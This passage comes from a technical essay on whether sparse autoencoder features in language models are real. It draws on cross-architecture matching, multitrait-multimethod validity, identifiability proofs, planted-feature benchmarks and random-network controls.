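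The general directions seem to persist across dictionary sizes better than individual latents do. The S direction was still present in the "short" latent, and the meta-latents from a dictionary of 49,152 latents resembled the latents of a dictionary of 3,072. A direction that has its own latent in a small SAE may be spread across many latents in a large one. The agreement between sizes is therefore stronger evidence for the direction than for any particular way of dividing it among latents. But both dictionaries come from SAEs, and the meta-SAE that connects them is one too, so all three could share a bias toward sparse sums of directions.

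## Finding the same feature with other methods and in other models

If every SAE is biased toward sparse sums of directions, training more SAEs won't reveal the bias. Researchers can instead look for the same feature with a method that makes different assumptions, or in a separately trained network. These comparisons come closest to what Wimsatt meant by multiple determination, but they are harder to score because different methods can describe the same thing in different forms.

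### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists had a similar problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated each test as a combination of a trait and a method of measuring it, either of which can affect the score. In one of their examples, from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. The courtesy ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the honesty ratings, but only 0.13 with courtesy scores on the word test. The 0.74 therefore probably had more to do with how children rate each other than with courtesy or honesty.

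Campbell and Fiske asked that different methods agree about the same trait (convergent validity) and tell different traits apart (discriminant validity). Checking both requires at least two traits and two methods. Campbell and Fiske also distinguished validity from reliability, which is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible. In these terms, retraining an SAE with a new seed measures its reliability.

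A small matrix for SAEs could have two features, "dog" and "Labrador", and three methods: an SAE, a supervised probe and a transcoder (a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input). Suppose that Labradors make up a fifth of all mentions of dogs and that each detector is simply on or off. For detectors that are rarely on, the correlation is roughly

$$r\approx\frac{n_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_A\,n_B}},$$

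where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of tokens on which each detector fires and $n_{AB}$ is the number on which both do. Suppose also that the probes are correct, but the SAE and the transcoder both have feature absorption, so that their "dog" latents miss Labradors. The correlations are then as follows, with those for the same feature in bold.

| | SAE: dog | SAE: Labrador | Probe: dog | Probe: Labrador | Transcoder: dog |
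|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE: Labrador | 0.00 | | | | |
| Probe: dog | **0.89** | 0.45 | | | |
| Probe: Labrador | 0.00 | **1.00** | 0.45 | | |
| Transcoder: dog | **1.00** | 0.00 | **0.89** | 0.00 | |
| Transcoder: Labrador | 0.00 | **1.00** | 0.45 | **1.00** | 0.00 |

The bold values are all high, and each is above every non-bold value in the table, but that isn't enough to show that all three methods found both features. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the relationship between traits to look the same whatever the method. Here, the correlation between "dog" and "Labrador" is 0.45 for the probes but zero for the SAE and the transcoder. The SAE and the transcoder agree perfectly about "dog" only because they make the same mistake.

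In Campbell and Fiske's examples, measuring different traits with the same method usually raised the correlations between them. Sparsity can do the opposite and make features look more distinct than they are.

### What each type of SAE assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, compared SAE types by the region of activation space in which a latent fires. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the latent can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept's activations from all others. In a TopK SAE, which latents fire depends mainly on the activation's direction, and the fixed $k$ suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

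For example, suppose three concepts lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin along the same line. A ReLU latent can fire on the third alone, but no single threshold isolates the second. A TopK SAE with zero biases can't isolate any of them, because lengthening an activation multiplies every latent's score by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent fires on all of a concept's points and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but no more than 0.5 on a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. TopK latents scored rather poorly on both. In a second experiment, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's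 variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension.

They also designed an SAE called SpaDE, which measures distances to learned points $W_i$ instead of projecting onto directions:

$$z=\text{Sparsemax}(-\lambda d),\qquad d_i=\lVert x-W_i\rVert_2^2.$$

Sparsemax turns the distances into non-negative values that sum to 1, many of them zero, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly it favors nearby points. SpaDE's best latents had a perfect score of 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE had latents that scored 1 for four of ten image classes.

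These scores compare each SAE with known categories, so they show which concepts a type of SAE can miss but not how many latents two types share. The concepts were also mutually exclusive, unlike most features of text. The results still help in judging matches between types. If a ReLU SAE finds a feature, a match in a JumpReLU SAE adds little evidence that it is real, because both types depend on flat boundaries. A match in a TopK SAE adds more. If only one of two types finds a feature, the feature may still be real but have a shape the other can't represent.

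*Archetypal SAE* (2025) keeps the decoder directions close to weighted averages of real activations, with the aim of making the dictionary change less between training runs. Applied to a TopK SAE for a vision model, the method gave separate latents for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws, with more structure than an unrestricted TopK SAE found. However, a restricted SAE can learn fewer dictionaries, so its runs might agree more even if the restriction had nothing to do with how the network works.

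Some methods can't be compared latent by latent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points. Models can represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane. An ordinary SAE can capture this circle with a few directions that span the plane, while a point-based method places landmarks around it. Matching directions to landmarks one at a time would give poor scores even though both methods had found the circle. A fairer test would compare the shapes the two methods reconstruct.

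### Probes, transcoders and weights

A supervised probe learns a direction from examples a researcher has labeled, and its training need not favor sparse activations. The direction of Chanin and colleagues' probe for the letter S was fairly similar to that of their "starts with S" latent, but the two gave different results for whether the feature was present in "short".

A probe can only find what somebody thought to label, and that may be a property the network never uses.

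Transcoder latents are trained to help predict a layer's output, while SAE latents are trained only to help reconstruct the activations they came from. If latents from the two methods fire on the same tokens, the SAE latent is less likely to matter only for reconstruction. But transcoders are usually trained for sparsity too, so their training also favors merging "blue" and "square" into one latent.

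Weight decomposition starts from the network's weights. In a simple version, it writes a weight matrix as a sum of components,

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

In weight decomposition, component $c$ reads the activation along the direction $v_c$ and writes its result along $u_c$. If $v_c$ closely matches an SAE's decoder direction, a later layer has weights that read that direction. This would be better evidence that the feature is part of the mechanism than a match with another SAE, since it doesn't come only from how the activations are distributed. It wouldn't be fully independent evidence, because weight decomposition typically looks for components of which only a few matter for any given input. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* also uses weights, but it starts from an SAE's decoder directions, so its method can test those directions but can't discover them independently.

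Researchers more often compare these methods on how readable or accurate their results are than on whether they find the same features. Most of the agreement they have measured is between networks.

### From two seeds to two architectures

Before SAEs were common, researchers compared individual neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports that only 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart in copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. Two neurons counted as counterparts if they were active on the same inputs, measured by the correlation between their activations over 100 million tokens. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used the same kind of correlation to match SAE latents between two small one-layer transformers, and later studies adopted their approach.

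Correlating activations, unlike comparing directions, doesn't require two networks to use the same axes. Separately trained networks need not share them, so the direction for Arabic script in one may have no special meaning in the other. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post, reports that about 98% of decoder directions matched across two transformers, but that one network's SAE reconstructed the other's activations worse than predicting their average would. The post concludes that the features are the same up to an unknown rotation. That would explain the failed reconstruction, but it would make the 98% match surprising, because a random rotation should leave corresponding directions nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. The matches may instead come from something the two SAEs share, such as their starting weights.

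Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared networks with different architectures. Pythia-160M is a transformer, a type of network built around attention. Mamba-130M has no attention and instead carries information forward in an internal state that it updates at each token. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of both models. For each Pythia latent they then found the highest correlation with any Mamba latent,

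$$\rho_i=\max_j\,\operatorname{corr}(a_i,b_j),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the two latents' activations over the same million tokens. The maximum is over about 590,000 candidates, so even unrelated latents will sometimes have a fairly good match. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the calculation with random SAEs of the same size and sparsity. The average score with real SAEs was 0.68, and a random average above 0.196 had less than a 1% chance of occurring. The average for neurons was only 0.29.

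They also compared Pythia with a second Pythia trained from another seed, and with new SAEs trained on the original Pythia. The table gives the average scores.

| Setting | New SAEs, same network | Second Pythia | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, L1-trained SAEs | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 |
| Small models, TopK SAEs | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 |
| Small models, tested on computer code | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.745 |
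| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 |

Changing the architecture made surprisingly little difference. In the first row, the score for Mamba is 0.319 below a perfect 1, but retraining the SAEs on the same network lowers the score by 0.194, about 60% of that shortfall. Much of the apparent difference between the networks could therefore be due to the SAEs. Agreement was lower with a third architecture, RWKV, averaging 0.61 when the researchers looked for Pythia's latents in RWKV and 0.49 when they looked for RWKV's latents in Pythia.

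The closest matches are the least interesting, however. More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba latent, but Wang and colleagues found that matches close to 1 were typically latents for a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Both networks receive that token as input, so a detector for it could match in any two networks that retain information about their input tokens. Latents for more complex concepts mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and latents with correlations below 0.2 were usually impossible to interpret.

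A moderate score is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues suggest that two latents can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. Feature splitting would also lower the score. If Pythia's SAE has one latent for dogs and Mamba's has five equally common ones for groups of breeds, the best correlation is only about 0.45, even if both networks represent dogs in the same way. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture, because they couldn't distinguish a missing feature from a complex one that matched poorly.

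The scores also don't fully test discriminant validity, because the highest correlation doesn't show whether the second-best candidate was almost as good. A latent for legal language might have a correlation of 0.5 with a legal latent in Mamba and 0.48 with a latent for formal writing in general.

### Comparing the arrangement of features

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) examines whether features are arranged the same way in different models, even if their directions differ. It pairs latents by activation correlation and compares the paired decoder directions in two ways. The first, SVCCA, finds the combinations of coordinates in the two spaces that correlate most strongly across the pairs, so it ignores rotation. The second, RSA, checks whether latents that are far apart in one model are also far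 apart in the other.

For the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents. The RSA score was only 0.195, though this was also far above its baseline of 0.0004. The two models therefore have similar large-scale structure, but the distances between individual latents agree only weakly.

Groups of related latents often matched well too. Between two Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Between two Gemma models, 21 latents for countries scored 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant.

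These scores describe only the pairs of latents that remained after filtering, usually about 20%. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs without a shared keyword among their top five tokens, and latents that had to share a partner. Because pairs needed a shared keyword to be included, part of the agreement comes from the selection. Random pairing is also a weak baseline, because it destroys every relationship between the latents, including those that come from the text alone.

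In a harder control, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs for Pythia-70M with SAEs for a copy of the model with random weights, and found very low similarity. This is evidence that the method doesn't find the same arrangement in every network that reads the same text. The evidence is weakened because only 2–4% of pairs passed the filters when they used SAEs they had trained themselves. The result also doesn't show whether two trained networks agree because they learned the same facts about text or because they use those facts in the same way.

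### One dictionary for several networks

Another approach is to train one dictionary for several networks from the start. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* did this with three vision models and found that concepts shared by all three tended to be more important. However, the training itself imposes alignment between the models, which partly explains why it finds shared concepts.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), the newest study of this kind, covers four language models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. The models come from different developers and divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers first aligned stretches of text that all four could process. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as latent 500, is meant to stand for the same thing in all four. During training, the models use the same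 set of active latents for each stretch of text, and each model's latent values must also help reconstruct the other models' activations.

The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. When 128 latents were then selected separately for each model on a given token, an average of 59 were the same across all four models. The median correlation between a latent's values in different models was about 0.79, 1.8 times as high as for separately trained SAEs that the researchers matched afterward.

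Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their training directly rewards agreement between models about which latents fire and how strongly. To avoid this problem, they froze the dictionary and added new models to it. One was Qwen3.5-2B, most of whose layers use a different form of attention. With the frozen dictionary, the model reached 97% of the reconstruction quality of its own dedicated SAE, so the dictionary is flexible enough to describe a network that wasn't used to create it. But the new model's encoder learned from latents that the original models had selected, so its agreement with them was still partly due to training.

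The training did not optimize for agreement about what the latents do, and the models agreed less on this. Scores for how clearly a description fits a latent correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for faithfulness, which concern the latent's effect on the output, correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. A separate test of how latents affect output gave a correlation of 0.48. Increasing the same latent did push all four models toward the same concept, but latents that detected particular tokens never had this effect.

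That last result weakens the evidence from correlations. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, latents for single tokens had the best matches across networks. If such latents rarely affect the output, the features that researchers can match most confidently are among the least likely to be part of the network's mechanism. The two studies used different models and SAEs, so someone would need to measure both the matches and the effects on output for the same latents.

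### Shared structure in the text

When two networks process the same passage, the passage itself can make their activations similar. A detailed enough description of the passage would predict both networks' activations, regardless of how each network used them. For example, traces of Arabic script in the activations could produce matching latents even if neither network used those traces.

Other shared conditions can add to the agreement. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text collection, the Pile. Ognev and colleagues used four models with different training data, but trained the shared dictionary on a single collection of English web pages. All the cross-network studies of latents also used SAEs or closely related methods, so a tendency to learn compound latents such as "blue square" would affect the latents from both networks in each comparison.

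Automatic labels add less evidence than they seem to. If two latents fire on the same tokens, a language model will describe them in the same way, and a description written for one will fit the other, so the labels only repeat the evidence from the correlation between their activations. Labels can also match when the latents are rather different, for example if the labeling model describes both as "formal language".

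One of Wang and colleagues' experiments avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on matching latents. They studied how Pythia-like transformers and Mamba continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting B after A when "A B" has appeared earlier. They replaced internal values in Mamba, measured the effect on its prediction, and found that Mamba combines information about A and B and retrieves it when A returns. Transformers use the same basic algorithm, but Mamba stores the information one token later, so two networks can share an algorithm and implement it differently.

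Researchers would need to combine several methods to rule out the text as the explanation for a matching feature. They could train networks on collections of text with as little in common as possible, then look for the feature in each network with both an SAE and a method that doesn't reward sparsity. They would match the results by when the detectors fire, not by their labels, and repeat the analysis on networks with random weights. They would also change the feature in each network and check whether the effects agree. If they do, the feature would be a part of each network, though the text might still explain why the networks learned it.

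None of these studies does all of this. Lan and colleagues used a random-weights control, and Ognev and colleagues tested effects in four networks, but both relied on sparse dictionaries and on text the models had in common. *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes varying the text by comparing SAEs from models each trained on a single language. That would address the most obvious shared cause, but the plan still relies on SAEs and activation correlations.

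## Tests where the right answer is known: proofs, synthetic data and untrained networks

SAE researchers can prove what an SAE should find in data of a given form, train one on artificial activations built from features they chose, or train one on a network that has not itself been trained. The microscopists who reported mesosomes lacked a comparable control, since they had no bacterium they knew to be free of mesosomes to test their preparations on.

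### When a sparse description is unique

A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions allow only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the directions. Identifiability can fail because several dictionaries fit the data, or because one dictionary can describe the same activation with different sets of latents.

For an example of the second, take a dictionary whose directions point east, north and northeast, each with length 1, and allow two active latents at a time. The activation (2, 1) is 2 × east + 1 × north, but it is also 1 × east + 1.41 × northeast. Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore disagree about which latents are active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that even a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable latent values.

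The trouble comes from overlap, since northeast has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both other directions. A classical condition, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* applies to SAEs, limits how much overlap is safe. Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. If

$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1},$$

then no activation has two different descriptions with at most $k$ active directions each. To see why, subtract one description from the other. The result is a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. Pick the direction with the largest coefficient, $c$. The other $2k-1$ directions have to cancel it, but each contributes at most $\mu\lvert c\rvert$ along it, so they can succeed only if $(2k-1)\mu$ is at least 1.

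With two active directions the limit is 1/3. With 64, as in most of Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, it is 1/127, or about 0.008. No dictionary of 16,384 directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions can meet that limit, because at least one pair must have a similarity of 0.035 or more. The best possible dictionary of that size could meet the limit with at most 14 active directions. An SAE with 64 may still work, because the limit is strict enough for the worst combination of directions, and most combinations are much less difficult.

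Nelson and colleagues use a more forgiving condition, the restricted isometry property:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary, $z$ is a sparse set of latent values and $\delta$ is a small number. Under this condition, a few directions added together never nearly cancel or strongly reinforce each other. Checking every combination would be infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for the latents that are active on some pair of real inputs. They prove that two SAEs with low reconstruction error that meet this condition must have nearly the same directions and latent values, if the latents occur in varied enough combinations. The proof covers only agreement between SAEs.

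### Proofs that an SAE finds the true features

Other proofs start from true features and address whether an SAE would recover them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every activation is a sum of a few features with non-negative strengths. The features must be nearly perpendicular, they must have a noticeable strength when present, and no feature may occur too often alongside another. The last condition is based on the share of activations containing feature $i$ that also contain feature $j$. The largest such share over all pairs, $\rho_2$, must be far below $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of features.

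Under these conditions, any rival solution either matches the true features or splits some of them into pieces that can be recombined. This definition of uniqueness is generous because it counts feature splitting as success. The theorem also covers only rivals that meet the same conditions. It excludes a dictionary of compounds by assumption, because "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

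Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their training method recovers every feature if the feature directions are random. In their simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as $\rho_2$ approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 6.25%. The limit would be 0.8% with 16,384 features. The share is 100% for "Labrador" and "dog", so any network that represents both a category and its subtypes breaks the assumption.

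The newest theory allows for this. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, suppose that activations are sums of at most $K$ true features out of $M$, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs with enough variety in strength. They prove that any smaller dictionary that describes the data exactly must use at least twice as many active latents on some input. They also prove that a dictionary with room for only $m$ features still approximately recovers the common ones. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and features are numbered from most to least common, the dictionary recovers feature $i$ whenever

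$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M}p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant. A feature has to be common compared with everything the dictionary leaves out. The theorem assumes that the limit on active latents equals the true $K$.

A further theorem from Peng and colleagues shows that a large enough dictionary has latents for both "dog" and "Labrador". Dorrell proved that an optimal dictionary cannot have both, but under different assumptions. Dorrell's loss penalizes latent values, so merging the two directions reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues only cap the number of active latents. They also assume that "Labrador" is sometimes stronger than "dog". Full absorption would require the "dog" latent to equal "dog" minus "Labrador", which would then sometimes be negative, and an SAE's latents can't be negative. This argument doesn't rule out full absorption if a general feature is always at least as strong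 as its subtypes, and nobody knows whether that is true in language models.

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. The latent for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered in the largest dictionaries. This decline disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that too strict a limit on active latents causes much feature splitting. These results favor SAEs more than most results do, though a bias shared by all the SAEs could also make directions persist.

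Real activations probably break some assumption in each of these proofs. In a language model, for example, no token is both "the" and "of", so not every combination of features can occur. Dorrell notes that one recent proof requires extremely sparse features whose directions never have a positive dot product. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that SAEs generally fail to recover all the features unless they are extremely sparse.

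One way around the problem is to change the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that calls identifiability "a stubborn issue in SAEs", describes work that holds an SAE fixed, with little overlap between its directions, and fine-tunes the language model to fit it. The model's activations are then sparse sums of the SAE's directions, and the model keeps most of its performance. But the original model may never have had these features.

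### Features with more than one dimension

All these theorems treat a feature as a single direction with a variable strength, but some features seem to need more than one dimension. According to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), language models represent the days of the week as the corners of a heptagon in a plane, and the months as the corners of a twelve-sided figure. When a phrase specified "very early" or "very late" on a given day, the activation in Mistral 7B moved toward the previous or next day, respectively.

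*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the idea of a continuous ring. It takes 49,678 passages of web text that end in a weekday and replaces that word with each of the seven days in turn, leaving the rest of the passage unchanged. This separates movement around the ring from shifts that the context causes. Both a ring and seven spokes need more than one dimension.

A plane has no preferred pair of axes, which creates a problem for SAEs. For example, the seven days of the week might lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday due east and Tuesday 51.4 degrees counterclockwise from it. Dictionary A has four latents, pointing east, north, west and south. Dictionary B has the same four rotated by 45 degrees.

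| Day | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 east | 0.71 northeast + 0.71 southeast |
| Tuesday | 0.62 east + 0.78 north | 0.99 northeast + 0.11 northwest |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all seven days exactly. The latent values add up to 8.88 over the week in A and 8.93 in B, so a sparsity penalty barely distinguishes them. Someone studying A might label the east latent "Monday", and someone studying B might label the northeast latent "Tuesday", although the network treats the two days alike.

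The two dictionaries do agree about the plane. Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular axes of length 1 for a subspace. Projecting onto the subspace means multiplying by $QQ^\top$, and rotating the axes by $R$ changes nothing:

$$(QR)(QR)^\top=QRR^\top Q^\top=QQ^\top.$$

Researchers can therefore compare projections instead of individual directions. The usual matching test works less well. East and northeast have a cosine similarity of 0.71, which just passes the 0.7 threshold, even though their latents respond most strongly to different days. In four dimensions, two sets of perpendicular axes can span the same subspace with no pair more similar than 0.5, in which case every latent would fail the test. Latents that share a real multidimensional feature can therefore have low reappearance rates, but their subspace should still recur, as it did to some extent in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments.

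*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* extends the argument to curved shapes. A concept manifold is a curve or surface along which the activation moves as a concept, such as the year or the temperature, varies. An SAE captures the manifold if a small, fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains it. It can instead tile the manifold with many latents that each cover one stretch. The paper's SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B fell between these two cases, a result the paper calls dilution. They used far more latents for each manifold than its subspace has dimensions, and those latents overlapped. On the year manifold, some latents tracked the last digit, firing once every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

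Two SAEs can tile the same curve with breaks in different places, which the paper gives as one reason dictionaries are unstable. Comparing tilings between seeds would show how much of the instability this explains. Matching decoder directions would not be enough, because directions that tile the same manifold need not be similar. When the researchers tried to group latents by manifold, decoder similarity failed, but measures of which latents fire together, or avoid firing together, worked much better.

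Manifolds also make the number of latents a poor guide to the number of features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models SAE training as dividing $N$ latents among features so as to minimize

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i),$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the error that remains when it gets $n_i$ latents. If a common feature has a shape that always benefits from another latent, it can use up a large part of the dictionary. The model assumes that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one of them. The paper acknowledges that feature absorption and overlapping features violate these assumptions.

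### Planting the features

Proofs describe ideal cases, and a trained SAE may do better or worse. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 feature directions. BatchTopK found 3 of them with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while an ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200. A dictionary of this shape can't come close to satisfying the classical overlap condition, so TopK's success shows that the condition is much stricter than necessary. It also shows that the other three SAEs failed at a task that was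 possible.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some features thousands of times rarer than others, which is closer to real text. All four types of SAE now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Reconstruction scores alone would not have shown that one SAE had found five times as many features as another.

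Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports an even wider gap. In 200 training runs on planted features, some of which occurred only when others did, reconstruction was nearly perfect but no run recovered the full dictionary. The typical feature's best match had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. No run merged the nested features, although in theory the optimal solution does. Proofs about optimal dictionaries, including Dorrell's, may therefore not describe the dictionaries that training produces.

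The features that Korznikov and colleagues planted occur independently of one another, unlike those of a real network. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They arranged 10,880 of them in trees, so that a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent. Other features are correlated, and about 34 features are active at a time. They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, since real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the network has features.

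Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best on this benchmark, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, improved their reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. No design recovered all the true features. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, which had no hierarchy, nested dictionaries gave Matryoshka SAEs no clear advantage over BatchTopK. The ranking of SAE designs therefore depends on the structure that researchers plant in the data, and nobody knows which structure a language model has.

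Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower bound. Its artificial activations are sparse sums of directions by construction, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model. Success on artificial data is much weaker evidence about real models, as Nelson and colleagues' experiments illustrate. One of their designs was almost perfectly consistent on planted data. Matched directions from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.999, and when a latent was active in either of two runs, its match was active in the other 99.7% of the time. On activations from Pythia-160M, these figures fell to 0.80 and 38%, slightly worse than for an ordinary TopK SAE (0.81 and 40%). Nelson and colleagues attribute the drop to difficulties in training, but the experiment can't distinguish this from the possibility that Pythia's activations are not the kind of sparse sum that the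 artificial data were.

### Choosing the wrong sparsity

Researchers have to guess how many features are active at once in a real network. Setting the limit on active latents too low favors compounds such as "blue square". If the limit is too high, almost any large dictionary can reconstruct an activation, so good reconstruction no longer requires finding the right directions.

Experiments with planted features show a narrow range between the two. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* ran synthetic tests with 48 circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes hidden in 128 dimensions. SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents and did worse with fewer or more. The range was somewhat wider in Peng and colleagues' simulations.

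A single target firing frequency may not suit every feature, however. Chen and colleagues' analysis implies that a latent learns a feature only if it fires more often than the feature occurs, but less often than roughly the square root of that frequency. If a feature occurs in one of every 10,000 inputs, the latent should fire on between 0.01% and about 1% of inputs. They therefore train groups of latents with different target frequencies. In their simulations, this recovered many rare features that a single target missed.

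### Untrained networks

Many latents from Gerasimov and colleagues' random copy of GPT-2 had good descriptions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained and random Pythia models over a wider range of sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on each normal model, on the same model before training, and on copies whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each token, with new noise every time the token appeared.

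The score for each latent's automatic description measured how well a language model, given only that description, could tell whether the latent fired on the marked tokens in a passage. In the largest model, scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while scores for the noise control were close to chance. Reconstruction metrics were also similar for trained and random networks.

These descriptions of the random networks are not wrong. A random network still passes on structure from its input. Suppose that an input $x$ is a sparse sum of directions, $x=Dz$, and a random layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$. The output is

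$$Wx=(WD)z,$$

which is a sparse sum with the same values $z$ and new directions. If one of those values indicated the word "cat" before the layer, it still does so afterward, and an SAE that finds it deserves its good label. As Heap and colleagues put it, the SAE may be faithfully interpreting the simple computation that a random network performs.

Random layers may themselves add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors and Gaussian noise through a small random network. In both cases, SAEs could represent the network's outputs more sparsely than its inputs at the same explained variance. A good sparse reconstruction is therefore possible even when the input has no features.

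Other comparisons have found differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap with trained versions narrowed as the models grew. They cite work on board games by Karvonen and colleagues, where SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, are not directly present in the input the way words are, so a random network has less to pass on.

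Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the two cases. For each latent, they took the share $q_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$, and calculated the entropy,

$$-\sum_t q_t\log_2 q_t.$$

The entropy is 0 for a latent that fires on only one token and 3 for one that fires equally on eight. In trained networks it rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it stayed low, because most latents responded to one or a few tokens. A latent that fires on many different tokens and still has an accurate description is much harder to explain as leftover input. High entropy alone is not enough, since the noise control had it too.

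### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping the trained network and randomizing part of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder weights at random values and trained the decoder and the firing thresholds. They trained these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with normal ones on tests that included probing and causal editing. Probing here means identifying a concept, such as a text's language, from a single latent, where guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing means changing one fact in the model's output without changing others.

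| Score | Fully trained SAE | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing with one latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Trained SAEs are clearly better at reconstruction and editing. The tie in probing is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because probing uses only the latents' values, which come from the encoder, and the encoder was still trained when the decoder was random. The random encoder is the fairer test, and the trained SAE scores only 0.05 higher there. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance.

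Korznikov and colleagues write in their abstract that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but the closest results come mainly from a third version, in which each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. This version explained 79% of the variance. Its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE, and it sometimes did better than the normal SAE at editing.

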